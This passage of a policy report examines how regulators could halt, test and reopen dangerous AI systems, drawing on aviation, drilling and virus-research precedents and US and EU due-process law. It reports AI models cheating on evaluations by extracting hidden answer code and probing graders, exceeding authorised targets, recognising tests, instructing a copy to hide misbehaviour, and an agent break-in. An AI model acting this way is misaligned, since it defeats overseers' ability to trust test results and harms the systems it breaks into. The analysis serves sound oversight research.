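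The FAA later concluded that all aircraft of the same design might be unsafe. The 33 rigs did not share a design, so Feldman had a good point about the need for individual findings. But the rigs did share a weakness in spill response. The ships, booms and crews needed for a second spill were already tied up with the first. The oil companies' emergency plans were also so alike that several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. A regulator could reasonably keep drilling halted, to avoid the risk of another blowout, until someone knew how to stop the first.

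The government appealed, and on 8 July a federal appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling in the meantime. Four days later Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second, which ran to 30 November. He defined the banned drilling by equipment type instead of water depth, and gave much fuller reasons, including the shortage of spill-response equipment. The second order stopped mostly the same rigs. The appeals court dismissed the government's appeal in September because the first moratorium no longer existed.

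Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt for defying his injunction. In November 2012 the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one, because the injunction had barred only the enforcement of the May order and the department had issued a new one. A company can therefore win in court and still face much the same halt a few weeks later, if the judge blocks the first order but doesn't forbid the agency from issuing a similar one. Salazar's second order did answer several of the judge's criticisms, though, and agencies should be able to correct a badly reasoned decision.

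Louisiana officials warned that the halt could eliminate up to 20,000 jobs, and an internal Interior Department estimate in July put the figure at about 23,000. A federal report in September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000, with all the losses temporary, because many employers had kept their rig crews on the payroll and few rigs had left the Gulf. The earlier forecasts had counted jobs on idle rigs as lost. Even the lower figure is a large burden to impose on workers whose rigs had not leaked, though the spill had closed fisheries and beaches along the same coast.

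Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, after his department had issued new safety rules. Drilling did not resume immediately, because each operator first had to show that it could cap and contain a blowout in deep water. The department approved the first permit for a well covered by the moratorium on 28 February 2011. In practice the halt lasted nine months, although the moratorium was in force for only four and a half. It ended once companies had built containment equipment that nobody had owned in April 2010.

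### Pauses on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus deadlier or help it spread so that scientists can study what a pandemic strain might look like. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, 39 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more time to decide on safety conditions, and no one wanted to be the first to restart while the debate continued.

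The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause had no end date and was to last while officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and wrote a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, exempted some projects during the pause.

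The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. No experiment had shown that the research was safe, and none seems possible, because the feared accident is rare but would have enormous consequences. The government instead required a panel of officials to review each risky proposal before funding it. The panel would ask whether the expected benefits justified the danger and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method. Very few proposals went through this review, so either researchers proposed little dangerous work or funders rarely recognised it.

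A broader policy was due to replace that procedure on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until his science office had revised or replaced the policy. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. The science office had 120 days, which ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. The order made no provision for a missed deadline, and under its terms the suspension continues until the office finishes. Unlike a drug company waiting for the FDA, researchers could do nothing to end the suspension sooner.

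### Which halts ended by date, and which by proof

| Halt | Length | What ended it, or can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 616 days | Proof that Boeing had repaired known faults |
| Boeing 787 | About 100 days | Proof that a battery failure would stay contained |
| EPA order under section 303 | 60 days at most without a lawsuit | A date, or the court |
| FDA clinical hold | No limit; the FDA must answer within 30 days | Correction of the stated problems |
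| Drilling moratorium, 2010 | Four and a half months officially; nine in practice | An official decision, then proof of containment for each well |
| Virus funding pause, 2014 | 38 months | A new review procedure |
| Virus funding suspension, 2025 | No limit; deadline for a new policy missed | Completion of the policy |

None of the completed halts ended because its original date arrived. Salazar lifted the moratorium before it was due to expire, and the flu researchers extended their pause well past its planned end. Dates still affected when regulators acted, since the 60-day limit got the EPA into court on time, but they did not indicate whether the activity had become safe.

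Safety was easiest to prove when investigators knew the fault, engineers could define a repair, and an expert outside the company could check the repair. The Boeing 737 MAX case met all three conditions and also had a written standard. FAA rules specify how hard the control column must be to pull and which failures an aircraft must survive, so Boeing knew what requirements it had to meet and the FAA knew when to stop asking for more.

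AI regulators have had the same advantages only in narrow cases. Fable 5 had one known bypass, which a classifier blocked, and government testers could examine the result. Perez calls the model's return "a structured reopening", a kind of return that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. Compliance with Italy's 2023 demands on ChatGPT was even easier to verify.

Regulators have at best part of what they need to decide when a model with a general tendency to break rules may resume operating. They may have seen the behaviour, as everyone did after the Hugging Face break-in, but no engineer can find and replace the part of the weights that produced it. Government institutes in the United States and Britain employ people who can test such models, but they have no agreed pass mark. They can report how often a model misbehaved in a test, but not whether that is rare enough for release.

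The approach taken with the 787 may be more practical in these cases. A regulator could let a model return under strong restrictions before anyone understands its behaviour, if testers had first shown that the restrictions would hold. This kind of restriction failed in the July break-in. Unlike a battery fire, a capable agent may search for a gap and try again when the first attempt fails. Testers would therefore have to attack the restrictions with a model at least as capable as the one inside, and repeat the tests whenever the developer improved the model.

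## Can anyone measure whether a halted AI system is still dangerous?

Testers can measure parts of the danger from a halted AI system, but nobody can yet combine them into a single measure that a reviewer could compare with a legal standard. Even one part can be hard to measure. In June 2026, one group's estimate of a model's ability varied by a factor of more than 20, depending on how the group scored the model's cheating.

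### Capability, propensity, safeguards and exposure

A reviewer who asks whether a system is dangerous could be asking about any of these:

- capability, or whether the system can do something harmful when someone tries hard to make it
- propensity, or how often it does such things when nobody has asked it to
- safeguards, or how well filters, account checks and isolation prevent the harm
- exposure, or how much damage the system could do given everyone else's defences

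Developers already report separately on what a model can do, how it is safeguarded and what it tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in hacking and in biology and chemistry, then describes the safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient for release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers get. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

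Astra is the more capable model, but it showed less of a dangerous propensity on this test. If a reviewer treated capability alone as proof of danger, an order could last as long as the weights existed, because developers rarely make a model less capable. The evidence for ending an order should therefore match the reason for it. Reviewers should test the model's propensity if the order was issued because it broke out, and attack the filter if the order was issued because someone bypassed it.

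Filters are probably the easiest of the four to test, but a high success rate can still be misleading. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the known bypass in over 99% of cases. If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The actual risk may therefore depend heavily on whether the company suspends accounts after a few blocked requests or lets people keep trying.

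### Exposure can fall while the weights stay the same

In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 security bugs, up from about 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that 271 of the April bugs came from a search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as opening a web page could trigger them. An attacker usually has to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

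Suppose officials had halted a model at the end of March because it could break into Firefox. A month later, the unchanged model would have had 423 fewer Firefox bugs to find. A reviewer who repeated the original test on the March version of Firefox would have missed the difference.

Design changes can have a similar effect. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes logs in which AI models repeatedly tried and failed to escape the browser's sandbox by one route, because engineers had earlier blocked that whole type of attack. The engineers' change made the models' skill useless on that route without reducing the skill itself.

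A company's fix reduces exposure only once users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The report is listed in Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on models that anyone can download. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so a reviewer should count exposure as lower only once most users have installed the fix.

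Halting a model until defenders have caught up can also slow the defenders, since Mozilla found most of the April bugs with the kind of model a regulator might want to halt. A containment order that let a closed list of software makers keep access would avoid this.

Mozilla is optimistic that Firefox has a finite number of bugs and that its engineers can eventually find them all, though it admits they haven't yet. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new bugs might appear as fast as engineers remove old ones. An assessment of exposure therefore needs a date, and an old assessment is weak evidence for renewing an order.

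### Three estimates from one capability test

Capability looks easier to measure than exposure, because testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 using a set of software tasks (METR, 2026).

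Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid attack code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work.

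METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the middle interval runs from under two days of work to more than five years. It is so wide because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it excluded the cheating.

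Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. A regulator worried about break-ins might care more about the cheating than about the task, because obtaining hidden source code is close to the behaviour that caused the trouble in July.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend in AI and other test results that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement when a measurement fails, but it would be a weak basis for a contested order because much of the evidence came from the developer. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over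 the published post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Two scores on the same day

The software around a model can change its score even when nobody suspects cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 scores for Astra of 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for the model.

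In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The set-up with OpenAI's features also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize tested both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort. At the low setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with OpenAI's features.

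OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with the earlier model. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard set-up gives a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A regulator would usually need the second kind of result, since a capable attacker will use the best tools available. Solving puzzle games is not dangerous, but there is no obvious reason why scores on hacking tests would not also depend on the tools a model is given.

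A halted model can become more capable while it sits in storage. If, in the second month of an order, someone develops a better way to preserve a model's reasoning, testers may be able to get the same weights to do things in the third month that they could not get them to do in the first. It is therefore fair for a regulator to ask for a new capability test at renewal, and for the company to ask why the new test set-up is realistic.

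### Models that recognise a test

Tests of propensity can also be less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that models were increasingly able to do this, and that it could affect their behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a reviewer's tests and still be dangerous once it is back in use.

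METR's 2026 evaluation of Sol suggests that the problem persists. Testers observed that the model often reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because if OpenAI could catch a model cheating and concealing its misconduct, it could probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed many fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

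It is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a model breaks out in six of 200 runs, the company retrains it, and it then completes 200 clean runs. The company may have removed the tendency, or the model may have learned to avoid the situations in which testers catch it. Running the same test again will not show which happened, especially if the company trained the model on the failed runs.

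METR thinks that testing before release cannot settle whether a system is dangerous, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A reviewer could usefully check how the company trained the repaired model. METR credits OpenAI with not training against its model's written reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. If a reviewer found that a company had trained a model this way during a repair, they would have good reason to give the clean runs less weight.

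### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

A model that passes every trial may still fail surprisingly often, even if it behaves naturally during testing. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is about 3/*n*.

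After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but the trials cannot rule out any rate up to that bound with 95% confidence. A popular system might carry out a million tasks a day, and at the upper bound it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

Testers would need 3 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $255,000, and 3 million would cost about $255 million. Short tests are much cheaper, but they are less likely to bring out the behaviour that worries people about agents.

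The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 0% result for Astra. The upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 6% after 50 trials without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. Any order or lifting condition that cites a 0% result should also state the number of trials.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the runs are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 different situations. A clean record is strong evidence about those situations but much weaker evidence about others. If the 30 were a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, as many as 10% of all such situations could still reliably cause a failure.

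Testers can get stronger evidence by making the trials harsher than normal use. If the system survives 3,000 determined attempts to provoke it, its failure rate on ordinary invoices should be far below 1 in 1,000. Engineers test bridges with loads heavier than the expected traffic for the same reason. But this approach depends on the testers knowing what provokes the system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developer had not planned for.

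The number of clean trials a regulator demands should also depend on how serious the failure would be. A thousand misfiled documents a day would be a nuisance, but a thousand attempted break-ins a day would be a national emergency. A regulator that demands the same number of trials for both will be too strict about misfiling or too lenient about break-ins.

### What a failed test can prove

Tests can also make safe systems look dangerous. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 5% are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous systems (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

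| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged systems, only 45 are dangerous, or about 32%. The test wrongly flags one safe system in ten, but safe systems are so common that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about two to one. The test is more reliable when it clears a system, since only five of the 860 cleared systems are dangerous.

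A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. It would flag about 50 of the 140 flagged systems again, and roughly 81% of those 50 would be dangerous. The second test adds much less if both tests share a flaw, such as an unrealistic simulation that causes safe models to fail.

A regulator could reasonably object that 5% is too low an estimate for systems it has already halted. Officials do not choose which systems to halt at random, and an agent that has broken into a supplier's computers is much more likely than most to be dangerous. If half of all halted systems were dangerous, 90% of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous.

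That reply is strongest when the order begins and weakens after a repair. If repairs of a certain kind work 95% of the time, the share of dangerous systems among those repaired is back to 5%, and a single failed test is again more likely than not to be a false alarm. Nobody knows how often repairs to AI systems work, because too few repairs have been made. Two honest reviewers could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the system is probably dangerous.

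### Predictions of human violence

Researchers have studied this problem in people for decades. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a secure hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then had to move 967 other patients like him to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, though it had considered all of them too dangerous for such places.

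Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed these patients for four years, during which about 20% assaulted someone and only 26 of the 967 returned to a secure hospital. In Pennsylvania, where a court ruling led to a similar transfer, Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found that about 14% later injured someone. The New York figures show that the state had gone on confining hundreds of people who turned out to be manageable elsewhere. Some of the original decisions may still have been right, since many of the patients were middle-aged and had probably become less violent over the years, and some remained under supervision.

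Later research found that clinicians predict violence better than chance, but not by much. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner compared psychiatric emergency patients whom staff expected to be violent with similar patients who caused no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group were violent, compared with 36% of the second.

Structured tools, which score a person on a fixed list of factors such as age and past offences, have not solved the problem either. Seena Fazel and colleagues published a meta-analysis covering nearly 25,000 people in the medical journal BMJ in 2012. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, a median of 41% went on to offend violently, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The tools were much better at identifying people who could safely be released than at identifying those who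 needed to be confined, the same pattern as in the table of 1,000 systems.

AI models are much easier to test than people, but the violence researchers knew how their subjects eventually behaved, so even a tool that is right 41% of the time has a known error rate. Steadman and Cocozza could check New York's predictions only because a court had made the state move people the state considered dangerous. Researchers have no comparable set of AI systems that failed a safety test and were then observed in use. The 90% sensitivity and specificity in the example are therefore invented, and no one can supply real figures for a general test of whether an AI system is dangerous.

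### No operating record while the system is off

A halted system also can't build up its own operating record, like the millions of flight hours behind the older Boeing 737s. A period without incidents while the system is off is no evidence that the system is safe, nor does it prove that the order is working and should continue.

Tests in isolation can provide some of the missing evidence, but they cannot reproduce the variety of real use, which includes badly worded requests, broken websites and customers who do things no tester would think of.

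A containment order can produce a better record than a pause order. If a system handled 3 million real tasks under restrictions without a failure, which would take three days at a million tasks a day, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall to about one in a million. The result would apply only to the permitted uses, so a clean record in chat would be little evidence of how the system behaves when it can send payments or log in to other computers. The regulator could then allow one more kind of use at a time and collect a separate record for each.

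All of this assumes that someone notices the failures. A model that conceals its actions can have a clean record even if it has failed. The 3 million tasks are much weaker evidence if the only monitoring is through customer complaints.

### When others can already do the same

How much danger a system adds also depends on what people could do without it. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

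For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was no better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag was six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased.

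The figures for hacking are similar. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short tasks and found it about level with closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its hacking index.

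An order might halt a closed model on its release day, 1 January, because criminals could use it to break into companies. If these lags hold, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between about May and August. Criminals could then use that model instead and remove its safeguards. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a long simulated attack. The order would still burden the company and its customers as much as before, but it would protect far fewer people.

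Uren (2026) takes this argument further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, saying that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He calls trying to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and thinks the effort would be better spent securing computer systems.

AISI instead describes the lag as time for defenders to protect themselves with the best closed models before others have similar abilities without the safeguards. This seems a better reading for a short order. Mozilla's April total suggests how much a software maker can repair in a month, so a four-month delay could be very valuable even if the dangerous ability eventually spreads to everyone. Uren is more persuasive about an order that officials have already renewed for a year.

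The average lag may also be a poor guide to an exceptional model. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A regulator should therefore compare the halted system with the specific models people can get, rather than assume the danger has spread just because four months have passed.

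Comparing a halted system's abilities with those of its rivals matters most when the worry is that people will misuse the system. If an agent breaks into computers on its own initiative, switching it off prevents the attacks it would have made, whether or not a rival is equally skilled. A regulator can therefore justify halting a reckless agent for longer than a well-behaved model with dangerous knowledge, even if both score the same on a hacking test.

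Regulators have much less time to act against open models themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.3, released the model's weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Regulators would have had to issue an order within those two weeks, before anyone could download a copy.

If regulators give rivals' models much weight, every company could defend its own dangerous product by pointing to someone else's, and the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for everyone. Regulators can partly address this by counting only models that people can already obtain, and by asking how much harm the halted system would add to what those models make possible. If it would add very little, keeping the system switched off may still express disapproval of the company, but it is hard to call that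 necessary for anyone's safety.

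## Who should review an order, how soon and on what proof?

An agency should be able to stop a dangerous AI system before anyone else has checked its evidence. An independent reviewer should then check that evidence within days, and a court should decide whether the order continues past the first few weeks. The state should have to persuade the court each time, and the developer, which holds most of the evidence, should have to hand it over. American and European laws on other suspensions take roughly this approach, but the main proposals for AI don't specify who should review an order or what standard of proof should apply.

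### Four possible reviewers

The agency that issued an order knows the case best and can reverse the order fastest. It holds the incident reports and any intelligence behind them, and under H.R. 9917 the Secretary of Homeland Security would have only five days to reconsider. But officials who have just called a system dangerous will find it hard to admit a mistake. Giving the review to a different official, as the CDC does with quarantine, helps a little because that official has less pride at stake. The reviewer would still share the blame, though, if the order were lifted and the system did harm.

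Agencies are also slow to write the standards that a halted system must meet. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, trace the path of a major American rule: up to 90 days of White House review, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 more days of White House review. If the agency wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs a separate approval that they say can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. Without an exemption, an agency could halt a model in an afternoon and need most of a year to write a general rule on what the model must pass. (It could write a test into the individual order instead, but different companies might then face different tests.)

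Independent engineers are better at noticing that a test was unrealistic or that a repair only taught the model to pass the test. They could rerun a short test in days, though long simulated attacks would take more time. The EU has a scientific panel for general-purpose models. Perez explains that it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model but can't compel access to the model or make anyone act on its findings. The field is also small, and many people who can test the best models have worked for the companies that build them. Others entered the field because they fear a catastrophe. Technical skill also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept.

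Judges know least about AI, but they are independent of both sides and can order both to produce documents. They can also act quickly, as when Judge Feldman blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium 25 days after it began. Their main bias is deference to the government on national security, the reason officials are most likely to give for an order. American judges also tend to review how an agency reasoned rather than whether it was right. As Mark and Scher explain, a court can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. An agency could pass that test and still be wrong about the model. Judges are less deferential about what a statute means, especially since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so a company may do better arguing that the law doesn't cover its system.

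A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is poorly equipped to decide a single case. In the United States, Congress would also be slow to cancel an order. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has been unable to cancel an official's decision by a vote of one chamber, so it would have to pass a law. The president could veto that law, and the president's own officials would usually have issued the order. Members also have reasons to protect an employer in their district or to punish an unpopular company. They would do more good by reviewing each year how officials had used the power.

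### The minimum in American law

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out a three-part test for how much process that requires. A court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how much another safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the burden of adding that safeguard.

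Suppose a halted model earned its developer $10 million a day, and one order in five is a mistake. Holding the hearing a week earlier would save the developer $70 million when the order was mistaken, or $14 million on average across all orders. A week of officials' and judges' time costs far less, so the test favours an early hearing after the order. But holding the hearing before the order would let the danger continue while everyone prepares.

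The Supreme Court made the same distinction in a case about horse racing. In June 1976 a horse trained by John Barchi tested positive for a drug after a race in New York. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days. State law gave him a hearing but set no date for it, allowed the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force meanwhile. He could easily have served the whole suspension before the board ruled.

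In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend John Barchi, a horse trainer, before a hearing because the state had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds well short of proof. A single expert's report was enough, "although untested and not beyond error". But the state then owed Barchi a prompt hearing that would finish "without appreciable delay", and the Court saw little or no public interest in making him wait. In a separate opinion, four justices wanted the full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it.

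In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a review taking up to 90 days could still be "prompt". A federal regulator had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the statute allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. The Court weighed the harm from delay, the reason for it and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. In a later case before the Court, a lawyer relying on *Mallen* summarised it as requiring an important government interest and "substantial assurance" that the suspension has some basis. The indictment supplied that assurance because a body outside the agency had already found probable cause.

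The June directive had no comparable support when Anthropic received it. CAISI, the government's testing body, could play a role in AI orders similar to the grand jury's in *Mallen*. If its testers had reproduced the fault before the order, a wait of some weeks for a full hearing would be easier to defend. If the agency issuing the order had only its own assertion or a competitor's report, the hearing should come within days. H.R. 9917 might not satisfy *Barchi*, because the quick stage of review is a request to the same Secretary who issued the order, and the court has no deadline.

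### Limits on the release of a model

Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of MIRI, apply these cases to a licensing scheme in which developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. They expect courts to require a hearing before the government ends a licence. They rely mainly on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from suspending the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents without first considering whether they were probably at fault.

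Mark and Scher would allow an order without a prior hearing when danger is imminent. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food this way, and Mark and Scher reason that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous. They are probably right that a court would allow it, but their comparison covers only the size of the harm, not the strength of the evidence. An inspector can see that poultry is rotten, while the evidence that a model is dangerous may be a disputed test, which is no more reliable because the feared harm is larger. That is a good reason to hold a hearing soon after the order.

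The developer mainly stands to lose the model's commercial value. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has any protected interest in a model it has not yet built, although money already spent might create one. They therefore advise legislators to specify at what stage the interest begins. They also favour licences that lapse unless renewed. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him neither a reason nor a hearing, because his entitlement ended with the year.

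A regulator could stop a model by letting its licence run out, and might owe the developer much less explanation than it would for a pause order on the same model. Legislators who choose lapsing licences should therefore give developers a right to reasons and a hearing in the renewal process. Mark and Scher leave aside whether the government would also have to compensate the developer.

### If a model's output counts as speech

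Developers would get stronger protection if a halt restricted speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor must bear the burden of proof and either license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and that the court must decide promptly. Under *Mathews*, by contrast, a court can let the government act before it has to explain why.

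Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write for one another to read, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. It probably also protects a model's output, as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not decided any of this. Even if it agreed, *Freedman*'s safeguards would not apply to a restriction that does not depend on the speech's content. An order to cut an agent's network access would probably be content-neutral. An order to make a model refuse questions about dangerous viruses probably would not be, so the government would have to show that the order served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn.

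An order forbidding publication of AI research would be the hardest to defend, because the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. Officials can now cite a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in, but it was far less dangerous than the hydrogen-bomb design that a court once stopped a magazine from publishing.

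Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection. That seems sensible here, since clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government have few drawbacks and would make an order harder to overturn.

### Proportionality and the right to be heard in Europe

*Mathews* concerns procedure, so a company could get a fair hearing and still face an excessive order. European courts also review the order itself for proportionality. The order must be capable of achieving its aim, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and the burden must not be excessive for the benefit.

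Suppose a regulator withdraws a model because people can trick it into finding software flaws. Withdrawal would work, so the order meets the first requirement. If a filter would block the trick just as well, the order fails the second. If the flaws are minor and already known, even the filter might be too much, because it would also block a lot of harmless coding. But European judges apply the test loosely to complex technical questions, and often ask only whether the authority made an obvious error.

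The AI Act takes its hearing rule from EU product-safety law. Before acting, a national authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The rule also covers providers of general-purpose models. It resembles the rule in *Barchi* but sets a minimum response time for ordinary cases. For emergencies, "as soon as possible" is no more exact than "without appreciable delay". The first reviewer is again the authority that acted, and the company has to go to court for an independent review.

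### Who should have to prove what

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that the state imposes the loss. If a developer had to prove that its system was safe, an official could keep any order in force by remaining unconvinced.

The developer holds the evidence. It is best placed to evaluate the system but also has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep it running, a conflict Perez calls the "epistemic conundrum" of AI. The developer designs the tests, interprets the results and influences how much outsiders see. If the state had to prove its whole case from outside, a secretive company would do better than an open one. Drug makers already have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and it's not obvious why AI developers should have less to prove.

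Lawyers can separate these two concerns by distinguishing the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge, which can fall on different sides. New York's racing rules did something similar. Once a horse tested positive, officials presumed its trainer had drugged it or guarded it carelessly, and the trainer could bring evidence against that presumption. The Supreme Court accepted the presumption as grounds for the interim suspension.

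After an AI system has broken out, a reviewer could likewise presume that a system running the same weights and software would break out again. The developer would then have to produce evidence that it had repaired the system. Once it did, the state would have to persuade the reviewer that the system was still dangerous.

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research makes a proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) that would clarify what the developer has to answer. Before release, the developer would have to produce a "national security case", a written argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the developer had claimed that nobody could get past its filters and someone did, it would have to repair that claim. Ortega admits that companies would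 be tempted to claim as little as possible, and suggests that officials check beforehand that each case includes at least the broad claims.

#### A burden that rises with time

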